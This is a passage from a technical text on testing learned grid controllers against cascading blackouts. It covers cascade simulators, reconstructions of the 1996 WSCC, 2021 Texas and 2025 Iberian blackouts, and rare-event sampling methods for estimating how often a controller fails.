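The hard threshold probably also distorts blackout sizes. An island whose frequency changes at 0.9 Hz per second loses none of its load, while one at 1.1 loses all of it. Blackouts of between 20 and 80 percent of the load are rare in the results, but a power law with an exponent of 1 would put three quarters of all blackouts above 20 percent in that range. The comparison between emission levels is therefore more credible than the size of any single blackout.

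With emissions at 20 percent of their 1990 level, adding twelve lines would bring the number of near-total blackouts back to the reference level. This works only if the added capacity stays in reserve, so a learned controller that used it to save money could cancel the benefit.

### Random trips on the 39-node grid

Nazari and Varmazyari let chance decide which line trips next. Their model is a stochastic hybrid system, which in general combines continuous dynamics with random jumps between states. Here the jumps are line outages, and a DC power flow replaces the continuous dynamics. Each overloaded line gets a weight of

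1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.05))

where m is its overload, and its chance of tripping next is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The program multiplies the chances along each path and uses them to calculate the expected load lost. On the 39-node grid, the same starting outage led to a gradual loss of load on some paths and to a sudden one on others, when the grid split.

The model as written makes overloads more dangerous than the formula suggests. Because the chances always add up to 1, some line is certain to trip whenever any line is overloaded, even by 1 percent. If one line is 1 percent over its limit and another is 50 percent over (with m as a fraction of the limit), their weights are 0.55 and 1.00, so the barely overloaded line trips first about 35 percent of the time. A controller would get no credit for reducing an overload from 50 to 1 percent, although on a real grid that could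 give it a lot more time to act. Adding a chance that no line trips before the controller's next decision would fix this.

### Learning which failures lead to which

Large sets of simulated cascades also show how failures spread. Researchers summarise these cascades in interaction or influence graphs, where an arrow from one failure to another is labelled with the probability that the second follows the first.

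Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph*, built an interaction graph from 130,000 OPA cascades on a 140-node model of the north-eastern North American grid. They divided each cascade into generations, groups of lines that fail at about the same time. In many earlier graphs, each node is a single line, so researchers have to guess which line in one generation caused which failure in the next. Guo and colleagues avoid this by making the whole group a node. If the loss of line 2 was followed once by the loss of line 1 alone and once by the loss of lines 1 and 3 together, the arrows from line 2 to those two groups each get a probability of 0.5. The resulting graph had only 672 nodes.

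They used the eigenvectors of the matrix of probabilities to find groups of failures that tend to keep a cascade going. They raised the capacity of the lines in the top five groups by 20 percent and ran OPA again. Cascades that went beyond the third generation became 90 percent less frequent, whereas upgrading the same number of the most frequently failing lines made them 57 percent less frequent. With 15 groups, the reductions were almost equal, at 97 and 96 percent respectively.

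Testers can use the graph to find starting outages that are likely to lead to long cascades. They still need the simulator, because the graph's probabilities come from cascades without the controller, and the controller's actions would change which failures follow which.

### Putting a learned controller inside the cascade

Many cascade simulators contain their own model of the operator. OPA redispatches generation at every step, and Huang and Qi's simulator for grids with a lot of wind power includes redispatch and load shedding. If the operator model stays active during a test, the controller gets credit for the model's actions. On the three-line grid with a flow of 330 MW, built-in redispatch could clear the overload after a single outage before the controller acts, so a controller that did nothing would pass.

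A tester should remove the simulated operator but keep automatic protection, such as load shedding at low frequency, because a real grid would have it anyway. Separating the two can take some work, since OPA uses one optimisation for both redispatch and load shedding. It is useful to compare the controller with a run in which nobody acts and a run with the original simulated operator. There is little reason to install a controller that loses more load than the simulated operator.

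The timing also has to be realistic. In a simple model of heating, a line whose loading jumps from a to b (as fractions of its limit) trips after

t = τ × ln((b² − a²) / (b² − 1))

where τ is the time constant with which the line warms up. With τ = 10 minutes, the loss of one line at a flow of 330 MW raises the loading of the others from 0.69 to 1.03, and they trip after 22 minutes. The loss of two lines at 300 MW raises the loading of the third from 0.63 to 1.88, and it trips after 2.2 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes has at least four chances to prevent the first trip. For the second, if the outage comes at a random moment, there is only a 43 percent chance that the controller makes any decision in time, and power plants then still need time to respond. A simulator that consults the controller after every outage, whatever the clock says, would hide this problem.

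Henneaux describes a later, fast phase of a cascade, in which electrical dynamics dominate and steady-state simulation no longer works. A controller that acts every five minutes can't respond to a frequency falling by 1 Hz per second, so it has to stop the cascade during the slow phase, where PRACTICE agreed best with the detailed simulation. A sensible test would therefore start the controller in a quasi-steady simulator and switch to a dynamic one when the grid splits or its voltage becomes unstable. The controller's earlier decisions still affect the outcome, because the lines it opened stay open and the reserves it used are gone.

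Measurements can fail along with the equipment. Bialek and colleagues name operators' poor awareness of the grid's state as an important factor in several large disturbances. A learned controller may have the same problem, particularly if it was trained only on complete data. Suppose the reading for the third line freezes at 100 MW when the other two fail. The controller receives a loading of 63 percent when the true value is 188 percent, so it has no reason to act. Adding independent noise to each measurement doesn't test for this. When a substation loses power in the simulation, its readings should freeze or disappear, and its breakers should stop responding to commands.

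A controller also needs to handle a grid that has split. Moving 10 MW of generation from the city to the generating region may be routine redispatch while the lines are in service. After the split, the same move worsens the shortage in the city and the surplus in the region. A controller whose training runs always ended at the first split has had no chance to learn this.

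## Replaying reconstructed blackouts

Cascade simulators often disagree about which lines trip after a severe outage. A past blackout provides a sequence of failures that actually happened, and instruments recorded much of it. A tester can rebuild the event in a simulator, let the learned controller act in place of the operators and see whether the grid survives. But the rebuilt grid is still a model, and the records cover only what happened without the controller.

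### Rebuilding an event from its records

Engineers start from several kinds of records. Sequence-of-events logs give the time at which each breaker opened and each relay operated. SCADA, the system that supplies control rooms with data, gives flows and voltages every few seconds. Phasor measurement units record voltages and currents many times a second against a shared satellite clock, so engineers can compare the timing of swings at distant substations. Reconstruction then goes roughly as follows:

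1. Set the network model to the state just before the first failure.
2. Apply the logged outages at their recorded times and simulate the grid's response.
3. Compare the simulated voltages, flows and frequency with the recordings.
4. Where they differ, look for equipment that the model represents wrongly, and correct it on physical grounds.
5. Once they match, check the corrected model against a different event.

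The last step guards against overfitting. Kosterev (2013) warns in *System Model Validation* that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that these models predict future responses only in principle, not in detail. A controller's actions lead the grid into states that nobody recorded, so a replay has to predict the grid's response to those actions as well as reproduce the original event.

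### August 1996: the model that stayed stable

On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructs the minutes before the break-up. The Pacific Northwest was sending a lot of power to California on a hot Saturday, with two 500 kV lines already out of service. At 15:42:37 another 500 kV line, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Smaller parallel lines then carried up to 115 percent of their thermal limits.

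About five minutes later, one of these lines tripped because of a relay failure and another sagged into a tree. Thirteen generators at the McNary hydro plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between north and south about every four seconds, and the swings grew until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected at 15:48:52.

When Kosterev and colleagues simulated these events with the industry's standard data, the grid stayed stable. The swings died out, the voltages didn't decline, and the dip in frequency was only 60 percent of the recorded one. They changed five things:

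- They modelled the direct-current link to Los Angeles in detail. The standard model held its power constant, while the real link had begun to swing with the rest of the grid.
- They added automatic generation control, which had replaced the lost generators mostly with plants farther upriver and so put more power on the weakened lines.
- They switched off the speed controls of large steam plants, which may take minutes to raise their output.
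- They represented the actual voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia River, some of which gave little support.
- They added electric motors to the load, to represent air conditioning and irrigation pumps.

The corrected model reproduced the swings well:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated frequency and damping |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
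| After generation control responds | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Negative damping means each swing is larger than the one before. Going by the last row, the real swings doubled about every 6.7 seconds and the simulated ones about every 8.4 seconds. The simulation is close enough to explain why the grid broke up, which was the purpose of the study, but it would give a controller about a quarter more time to stop the swings than the real grid would.

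Kosterev and colleagues compared the frequency and damping of the swings, the behaviour of the direct-current link, the average voltages and flows, and the timing of the swings at different places, but didn't require every curve to match. These are sensible criteria for a controller test too, which should also reproduce approximately the time available for each decision.

Even when a simulation matches the recorded event well, the cause can remain in dispute. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs reported reproducing the growing swings without motors in the load model. They argued that the grid would have become unstable even with much healthier voltages, and that retuning the stabilisers at three plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the discussants had chosen their load model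 to create negative damping, without regard to the actual mix of loads. In the paper's own model, extra capacitors, including some for voltage support, would have prevented the break-up. A controller that works by supporting voltage might therefore pass in the paper's reconstruction and fail in the discussants'. I would trust the version with the physically justified loads more, but a tester should run both.

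### February 2021: a shortage on a synthetic grid

The Texas shortage of February 2021 lasted for days, so its reconstruction follows hours instead of seconds. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *An Open-source Extendable Model and Corrective Measure Assessment*, built an open synthetic grid with 2,000 nodes, 606 generators and 3,206 branches. They scaled its demand and generation to published totals for each region and upgraded 59 branches so that it could carry the flows before the storm. For each hour, the program does the following:

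1. Set the available generation from outage records and renewable output.
2. Set demand to the forecast made seven days earlier, minus any load still disconnected from the hour before.
3. Look for a feasible dispatch with DC power flow. If there is none, or if reserves are too low, disconnect more load.
4. If reserves are ample, gradually reconnect load.

*A Preliminary Study on the Role of Energy Storage and Load Rationing*, a 2021 paper that also simulates the event on a 2,000-node synthetic grid, describes its simulated load shedding as a close approximation of the actual load shedding. The comparison mainly tests whether the model gets the supply right, because both figures start from a demand forecast. Nobody could measure how much power the disconnected customers would have used, so the "actual" shedding is the forecast minus the actual load. Suppose the forecast is 70 GW, the actual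 load is 45 GW and the simulated grid can supply 46 GW. Recorded shedding is then 25 GW and simulated shedding is 24 GW. If customers would really have used 75 GW, both figures are 5 GW too low but still differ by only 1 GW.

Supply is uncertain too. Wu and colleagues found that generating capacity exceeded the actual load by more than the required reserve. They suggest stability limits, reactive power and the cap on wholesale prices as possible reasons, but their model includes none of these. They also took the regional distribution of load shedding from the records, so a match between the simulated and recorded distributions would not independently validate the model.

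The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Wu and colleagues tested protecting plants against the cold, building direct-current links to other grids, adding storage and paying more customers to reduce demand, and found that the value of each measure depends on the others. A follow-up, *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), shows that either scaling interruptible industrial and commercial load to 700 percent of its actual level or cutting residential demand by up to 27 percent would have avoided 75 percent of the forced load shedding. Neither measure alone prevented all of it in the model, but some combinations did.

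A tester could replace the program's load-shedding rule with a learned controller and see how it manages scarce power over several days. The model is much less suited to testing line switching, because its lines are fictional. The generator outages also stay the same whatever the controller does. But in the real event, some gas facilities lost power when utilities disconnected load, so a controller that shed load in the wrong places could have caused more plants to fail.

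### April 2025: a cascade of rising voltage

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, because plants that absorb it hold the voltage down. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. If it rose far enough, a relay disconnected a plant, which removed the rest of that plant's absorption and raised the voltage at neighbouring plants.

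Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's briefing give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power swings at 0.63 Hz, driven by a converter |
| 12:19–12:22 | Swings at 0.2 Hz between large areas of the European grid |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and voltages rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
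| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Operators had stopped the earlier swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both actions raised the voltage. Shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered it. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to switch on the rest by hand. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. In the panel's simulations, larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept the grids synchronized.

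Even an official investigation may lack the data for an accurate replay. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the investigating panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution operators and generating companies. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, notes that many of the devices that tripped early had no high-resolution measurements.

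The voltage at Granada rose by 16–17 kV in about a minute. Albustami and Taha (2026) point out in *The Iberian Blackout* that the panel's static models reproduce only 3–4 kV of this rise. A replay with such a model would leave the voltage about 13 kV too low, and the cascade would probably not start unless the tester tripped the transformer by hand.

### Recreating the mechanism on another grid

Albustami and Taha recreated the blackout's mechanism on a 2,000-node synthetic grid instead of modelling Spain's grid. One area of 431 nodes stands in for the Iberian Peninsula. They added renewable plants with overvoltage relays, then reconnected lines, cut exports and reduced the plants' output. The area never separated from the rest of the grid in 57 simulations of this setup and its variants.

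They then made the area more like Spain on that day, with more plants at fixed power factor, fewer conventional generators, weaker connections to its neighbours, a surplus of reactive power and rooftop solar that trips at high voltage. This time, reducing renewable output by 708 MW over 48 seconds caused a collapse. The first plant tripped after 15.2 seconds, 14 more followed within two seconds, and the area separated 4.1 seconds after the first trip. In Spain, the lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first trip near Badajoz. All the trips in the simulation followed from relay settings, so the cascade could take a different course when conditions changed:

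| Condition | Large plants tripped before separation | Time from first trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 16 | 4.1 s |
| No reduction in renewable output | 0 | No separation |
| Plants control the voltage | 0 | No separation |
| Absorption continues after a plant trips | 6 | 40.0 s |
| No added reactive surplus | 4 | 17.3 s |
| Relays act after 50 ms instead of 1 s | 26 | 2.3 s |

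The reconstruction only partly matches the 28 April blackout, so it can't be treated as a replay. The voltage rises too slowly, a different plant trips first, the connection to the neighbouring grid is too strong, and generation disappears too fast. The scenario is still a good test of whether a controller can handle an overvoltage cascade.

Albustami and Taha also developed a fast screening method. For each possible event, it estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the next second or two and compares it with the relay's setting. In the collapse-prone state, it flagged all 33 events that caused further trips, along with 11 harmless ones. Among 185 events on four other test grids, the largest a 2,224-node model of Great Britain, it flagged all 55 dangerous ones and only five harmless ones. They checked these results against simulations of the same models, not against field measurements.

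The method can also calculate how much fast reactive power would prevent the trips, which gives testers a baseline for a learned controller. On the four test grids, it found a sufficient action for 34 of 60 threatening events, and none of the 34 led to a trip within one second. But six of them cascaded later, and a test that stopped after one second would have missed those failures.

### What an N-1 list would have missed

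Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, concluded that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". That describes the whole sequence, but a single loss can be enough to start such a cascade. In the collapse-prone state that Albustami and Taha built, losing any one of 20 of the 26 large renewable plants made others trip. An N-1 analysis could include all 20 losses and still miss the danger, because it ordinarily checks line flows and transmission voltages but not the relays inside plants. Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. An N-1 list would also omit the event that started the final voltage rise, because the plants involved reduced their output rather than failed.

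In 1996, a planner could have simulated the right line outage and still missed the blackout, because the swings die out in the standard model. Even in the corrected model, the grid stays stable unless the McNary generators also trip. An N-1 list treats the line outage and the loss of thirteen generators as unrelated events, although low voltage after the outage put the generators under strain.

The Texas shortage was too large for any list of single or double outages to represent. Reproducing it requires a cold-weather scenario with many plants out at once.

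### Once the controller acts

Suppose 330 MW flows over the three-line grid when line 1 fails at 12:00. Nobody reacts, line 2 overheats and trips at 12:22, and line 3 follows. A tester then replays the log with a controller that cuts the flow to 320 MW by 12:10. Both remaining lines are within their limits, so neither should trip. But the replay still removes line 2 at 12:22, line 3 overloads, and the controller fails the test even though it had prevented the original cascade.

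A script can also understate the effects of a controller's mistake. If the controller mistakenly opens line 3 at 12:05, line 2 has to carry all 330 MW and would trip within about a minute, but the script keeps line 2 in service until 12:22.

A fixed script is therefore a fair test only until the controller's actions start to affect the recorded events. To go further, the tester has to sort the log by cause:

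| Recorded event | What to do in the replay |
|---|---|
| A failure unrelated to the state of the grid | Keep it at the recorded time |
| A trip caused by current, voltage or frequency | Simulate the relay or the overheating line |
| An action by the operators whom the controller replaces | Remove it |
| An action by a neighbouring operator or plant owner | Replace it with a rule that responds to the simulated grid |

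Whether the tester scripts a generator trip or models the protection that caused it can decide the result. In the 1996 blackout, the McNary generators tripped while providing heavy voltage support. If the tester scripts their loss, the controller has to stabilize a grid that is already starting to swing. If the tester models their protection, a controller that raises the voltage in the five minutes after the first line outage might prevent the trips.

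Relay settings are often unknown, but the records can narrow them down. If one plant stayed connected at 436 kV and tripped at 438 kV, its threshold lies between the two, assuming the relay acts without delay. The tester can draw several sets of plausible settings, discard those that fail to reproduce the blackout with the original operators' actions, and run the controller on the rest. If the controller succeeds with some settings and fails with others, better relay data would be more useful than more simulations.

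The replay's starting time also affects how many decisions the controller can make. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism, so a controller that acts every five minutes would probably make none. If the replay starts with the swings at 12:03, the controller can act five or six times before the voltage rises at 12:32. Starting earlier also means modelling more human decisions. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. The simulator has to include both voltage and generator dynamics, because reconnecting lines damped the swings but raised the voltage, and DC power flow models neither effect.

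None of these reconstructions of the 1996, 2021 and 2025 events put a learned controller in charge. They provide much of what such a test would need, but the tester would still have to connect the controller and model the other operators.

### Which events get replayed

Each replay covers one event, and investigators document blackouts much better than near misses. On 22 April 2025, six days before the Iberian blackout, voltages in south-western Spain rose by around 20 kV in under two minutes and exceeded 440 kV in places. Two days later, they fell about as fast. EPRI notes that nobody has published a comprehensive report on either voltage swing.

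These near misses would make good tests of both reconstructions and controllers. A reconstruction that also produces a blackout on 22 April must be wrong, however well it fits 28 April. A controller that disconnects a tenth of all customers at the first sign of trouble might do well on a set of famous blackouts, but testing it on near misses would show that it causes unnecessary outages on days when the grid would have recovered.

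Well-known blackouts may also be familiar to the controller being tested. The Texas data and the code for the Iberian study are public, so a developer may have trained a controller on them or picked the version that performed best on them. Testers can check for memorisation by changing details, such as which plant trips first or where the voltage is highest. If the controller handles the original event but fails after small changes that make it no harder, it has probably memorised that event without learning to handle the mechanism behind it.

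Blackouts that happen after training avoid this problem if testers can reconstruct them quickly. According to Power Magazine, the Iberian panel recommended a standard procedure for saving a common European grid model immediately after a major event. Such a snapshot would give testers an accurate starting point before the blackout enters any training data.

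## Estimating the probability of rare failures by simulation

Replaying a blackout shows whether a controller copes with one sequence of events, but not how often it would fail over years of operation. To estimate that, a tester samples scenarios from a probability distribution, runs the controller in each one and counts the failures. A controller good enough to install should rarely fail, so this method can take an impractical number of runs.

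### How many runs direct sampling needs

Direct Monte Carlo simulation draws n independent scenarios and uses the share that end in failure as the estimate. If the true failure probability is p, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p) is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

When the failure probability p is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so a 10 percent error requires about 100 failures. If p is 1 in 10,000, that means about a million runs, which would take 12 days on one processor at one second per closed-loop run. If p is 1 in a million, the simulation would take more than three years. A smaller campaign of 10,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures when p is 1 in 10,000.

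### Drawing failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a proposal distribution g that favours failures. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x under the real scenario distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ I(x) × f(x) = Σ I(x) × (f(x) / g(x)) × g(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I × f/g when the scenarios come from g. The tester therefore draws n scenarios from g and computes

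estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

The ratio f/g is the weight of a scenario. The estimate is right on average as long as g can produce every scenario that ends in failure. The controller can remain a black box because it follows the same rule whether the outages are drawn from f or g, so its choices cancel out of the weight.

Take the earlier three-line example, where each line is independently out 1 percent of the time and at least two are out in 2.98 of 10,000 cases. If that counts as a failure, direct sampling needs about 335,000 runs for a 10 percent error. Now let the proposal take out each line with a probability of 50 percent, so that half of the runs fail. A run with two lines out has a weight of 0.01² × 0.99 / 0.5³ = 0.000792, and a run with all three out has a weight of 0.01³ / 0.5³ = 0.000008. The estimate averages

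0.375 × 0.000792 + 0.125 × 0.000008 = 0.000298

which is correct, and 165 runs are enough for a 10 percent error.

A proposal that produces more failures isn't always better. If the proposal takes out each of the three lines with a probability of 99 percent, almost every run fails, but usually with all three lines out. Double outages make up 99.7 percent of the true failure probability, yet they appear in only 3 percent of these runs. Estimating the failure probability with a 10 percent error therefore takes about 3,300 runs.

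The ideal proposal is

g*(x) = I(x) × f(x) / p

The ideal importance sampling distribution produces only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight equals the failure probability p, so a single run gives p exactly. This distribution can't be used directly, because its formula contains the unknown p and it requires knowing in advance which scenarios fail. Practical methods try to approximate it. None of them corrects errors in the assumed scenario distribution f, so if f ignores shared causes, the result is a precise but wrong estimate.

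### When the limits are known and linear

Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, came close to the ideal for a special class of failures. They use DC power flow, assume that uncertain demand and generation follow a normal distribution, and count a failure whenever the voltage angles of two connected nodes differ by more than a limit. Because everything is linear, they can calculate the exact probability P_j of violating each limit j on its own. Their sampler then works as follows:

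1. Pick a limit at random, with probability proportional to P_j.
2. Draw demand and generation from the part of their distribution that violates this limit.
3. Count the total number S of limits violated.
4. Average 1/S over all draws and multiply by the sum of all the P_j.

Dividing by S, the number of limits a state violates, prevents states that violate several limits from being counted more than once. Suppose two limits each have a 2 in a million probability of being violated, and both are violated in 1 case in a million. The two probabilities sum to 4 in a million. Half of the draws have S = 1 and half have S = 2, so the average of 1/S is 0.75. Multiplying the sum by this average gives 3 in a million, the correct probability that at least one limit is violated.

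On a Polish grid model with 2,383 nodes and 5,772 limits, 10,000 draws gave a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ with a relative error of 0.24 percent. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10²⁴ runs for a 10 percent error. But the problem was easier than it looks, because the probabilities of the individual violations already place the answer between 3.6 × 10⁻²³, the probability of the most likely one, and 4.2 × 10⁻²³, the sum over all limits. The estimate also depends on the normal distribution being accurate far beyond any data, so it is a good test of the sampler but not a credible probability for the actual Polish grid.

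A learned controller's failures aren't defined by a list of linear limits, but Owen and colleagues prove that the method works for any list of events, provided the tester can sample outcomes in which a chosen event occurs and check which others occur too. The list could be the dangerous sets of outages that Eppstein and Hines collected. The tester picks a set, takes out its components, draws the other outages at random and runs the controller. Replacing 1/S with I/S in the average, where S is the number of listed sets that are out and I is 1 if the controller fails and 0 otherwise, then estimates the probability that at least one listed set goes out and the controller fails. This estimate excludes failures that involve no set on the list.

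### Learning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

If no such list exists, the tester can learn a proposal from earlier runs. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions h(x; v) with adjustable parameters v, such as a separate outage probability for each line. It then looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. As Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, explain, the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(g*/h) over scenarios drawn from g*. Only the term with h depends on v, so minimising the divergence means maximising

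Σ I(x) × f(x) × ln h(x; v)

This is a maximum-likelihood fit to the failures. If the proposal gives each line a separate, independent outage probability, the best fit sets that probability to the share of failures in which the line is out. On the three-line grid, this share is 67 percent, and the resulting proposal needs about 124 runs to reach a 10 percent error. It can't match the ideal because independent outages sometimes leave two or three lines in service.

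The first batch of runs may contain no failures to fit, so the method approaches them gradually:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 scenarios from the current proposal, which is initially the real distribution, and run them.
2. Rank them by severity and keep the worst 10 percent, or all the failures if there are more.
3. Fit the proposal to these scenarios, giving each its weight f/g.
4. Repeat until at least 10 percent of the runs fail, then fit once more to the failures.
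5. Freeze the proposal, draw a fresh batch and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

The fresh batch keeps the estimate unbiased. Reusing the runs that shaped the proposal could make it look better than it is.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Subset simulation doesn't need a proposal distribution. It defines a series of events F₁, F₂ and so on, each contained in the one before, which lead up to the failure F. The failure probability is then a product:

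p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × ... × P(F given the last level)

Four factors of 10 percent make 1 in 10,000, and estimating a probability of 10 percent is easy. With 1,000 scenarios per level, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the real distribution and set the first severity threshold so that the worst 100 lie beyond it.
2. Use each of these 100 as the start of a chain of nine more scenarios. Propose small random changes, reject any that bring the severity back below the threshold, and accept the others with probabilities that preserve the real distribution beyond the threshold.
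3. There are again 1,000 scenarios. Set the next threshold at the worst 100 of them and repeat.
4. Once at least 100 scenarios are failures, use the share that fail as the last factor and multiply.

Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, tested this on a 9-node grid with three uncertain loads and two wind farms. They simulated one severe short circuit and measured how much longer it could have lasted before the generators lost synchronism. An estimate took about 3,700 runs, and they repeated the whole procedure 100 times:

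| Method | Runs per campaign | Average estimate | Variation between campaigns | Unstable cases per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 3,700 | 4.89 in 10,000 | 33% | 489 |
| Direct sampling | 3,700 | 4.43 in 10,000 | 69% | 1.6 |
| Direct sampling, one large campaign | 100,000 | 4.80 in 10,000 | 14% (calculated) | 48 |

Of the 100 small direct sampling campaigns, 22 produced no failures and would have given an estimated probability of zero. The lowest estimate from subset simulation was 1.75 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 19,000 runs to reach a variation of 33 percent, so subset simulation reduces the number of runs by a factor of five here. If the 1,000 scenarios at each level were independent, the variation would be about 17 percent. It is probably higher because scenarios in the same chain resemble each other.

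The many unstable cases also help to explain the failures. Liu and colleagues compared each input's distribution in the unstable cases with its usual distribution and found that low demand at one node was the main cause. They suggest raising demand there, for instance by charging a battery. Direct sampling produced only one or two failures per campaign, too few to reveal this cause.

For simulations that unfold over time, the same idea is called splitting. When a run comes close to failure, the program saves the run's state and continues from it several times with different random events. In a controller test, the saved state must include the controller's memory, if it has any. Splitting doesn't help if the rest of the run is deterministic, because all the copies end the same way.

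*Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (Ansari, Mazhari and colleagues, 2020) estimates how likely a standard test system with 3,405 MW of generation is to run short. At a demand of 2,900 MW, the probability is about 7 in 100,000. Direct sampling needed 1.2 million evaluations for a 10 percent error, while splitting used about 36,000. At 2,850 MW, direct sampling needed 3.3 million and splitting used about 34,000. The comparison sets a target error only for direct sampling, so the ratios between these counts may differ at equal precision. Each evaluation only adds up the available generating capacity and does not model the network.

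### Rare cascades

Kim, Bucklew and Dobson applied splitting to cascading blackouts in 2013. In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) say that splitting makes such studies more efficient, but warn that each segment of a cascade may still need a huge number of runs on a large grid. They use sequential importance sampling instead. At each stage of the cascade, the program multiplies every component's outage probability by a constant, such as 1.5, up to a cap. The cascade's weight is the product, over all stages, of the true probability divided by the modified one. A cascade with five amplified outages appears almost 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as often as it would under the true probabilities, and its weight of roughly 0.13 corrects for this.

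Guo and colleagues tested the method with a simplified OPA simulator on a 300-node grid with 24,000 MW of demand. For losses below 1,000 MW, 2,000 weighted runs gave almost the same probabilities as 50,000 direct runs. The direct runs produced no larger losses, while the weighted runs produced losses of up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability of nearly 10⁻⁸. On a Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 nodes, 2,000 direct runs produced no losses above 4,000 MW, while the weighted runs produced some above 6,000 MW.

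The method finds larger cascades than direct sampling does, but its probability estimates for the largest ones may be poor. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ from 2,000 runs could come from a single cascade with a weight of 0.00002, and a far more likely path to an equally large blackout may be missing from the sample. With stronger amplification (a factor of 2), the program found losses of more than 2,000 MW on the 300-node grid, but its estimates for losses below 600 MW became less accurate than those from direct sampling.

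A controller would change the flows, and therefore the outage probabilities, at every stage. The weights remain correct if the program calculates both the true and modified probabilities from the state the controller produced.

### Secondary overloads on a 240-node grid

*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) shows how these methods work on the western North American grid when the accurate simulator is too slow to run for every sample. It considers the most common transmission fault, a short circuit between one phase of a line and the ground. Protection opens only the faulted phase and closes it again after a fraction of a second. Usually nothing else happens, but occasionally the resulting power swing overloads a distant line or transformer.

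An electromagnetic simulation, which follows all three phases in microsecond steps, takes about 29 seconds of computing per simulated second on this 240-node model, so 100,000 ten-second runs would take about 11 months. Almada and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a much simpler model that takes about 0.19 seconds per run and consists of linear equations for the voltage angle and frequency at each node. While the phase is open, the surrogate multiplies the line's connection strength by α and adds random noise of size σ at both ends.

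*Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of this work, assumed values for the connection strength and the noise. Including the noise changed which lines the model predicted would overload, so the assumption mattered. The new study fits both parameters to detailed simulations of faults on 25 lines, each at 46 levels of generation and demand. Because the surrogate is linear, its mean and spread follow from deterministic equations, so the fit needs no random sampling. The best values were α = 0.516 for the connection strength and σ = 1.5 for the noise. This α is lower than the 2/3 one might guess from the fact that two of the three phases remain connected.

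The fitted surrogate's average error in angles and frequencies was 9.8 percent on 25 other lines, with the phase open for longer than in the calibration. The errors ranged from about 24 to 40 percent with α = 2/3 and no noise.

Almada and colleagues then used the surrogate to estimate how often the overload time, summed over all monitored lines, exceeds various thresholds within ten seconds. They compared direct sampling with a cross-entropy method that adjusts which line fails and how long the phase stays open:

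| Total overload time | Probability per fault | Direct runs and error | Cross-entropy runs and error | Average weight of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 s | 5.6% | 125,000, 1.2% | 30,000, 3.0% | 1.3 |
| Above 0.5 s | 2.6% | 175,000, 1.5% | 45,000, 2.1% | 0.5 |
| Above 5 s | 0.79% | 250,000, 2.2% | 110,000, 3.0% | 0.7 |
| Above 10 s | 0.29% | 300,000, 3.4% | 160,000, 7.1% | 2.1 |

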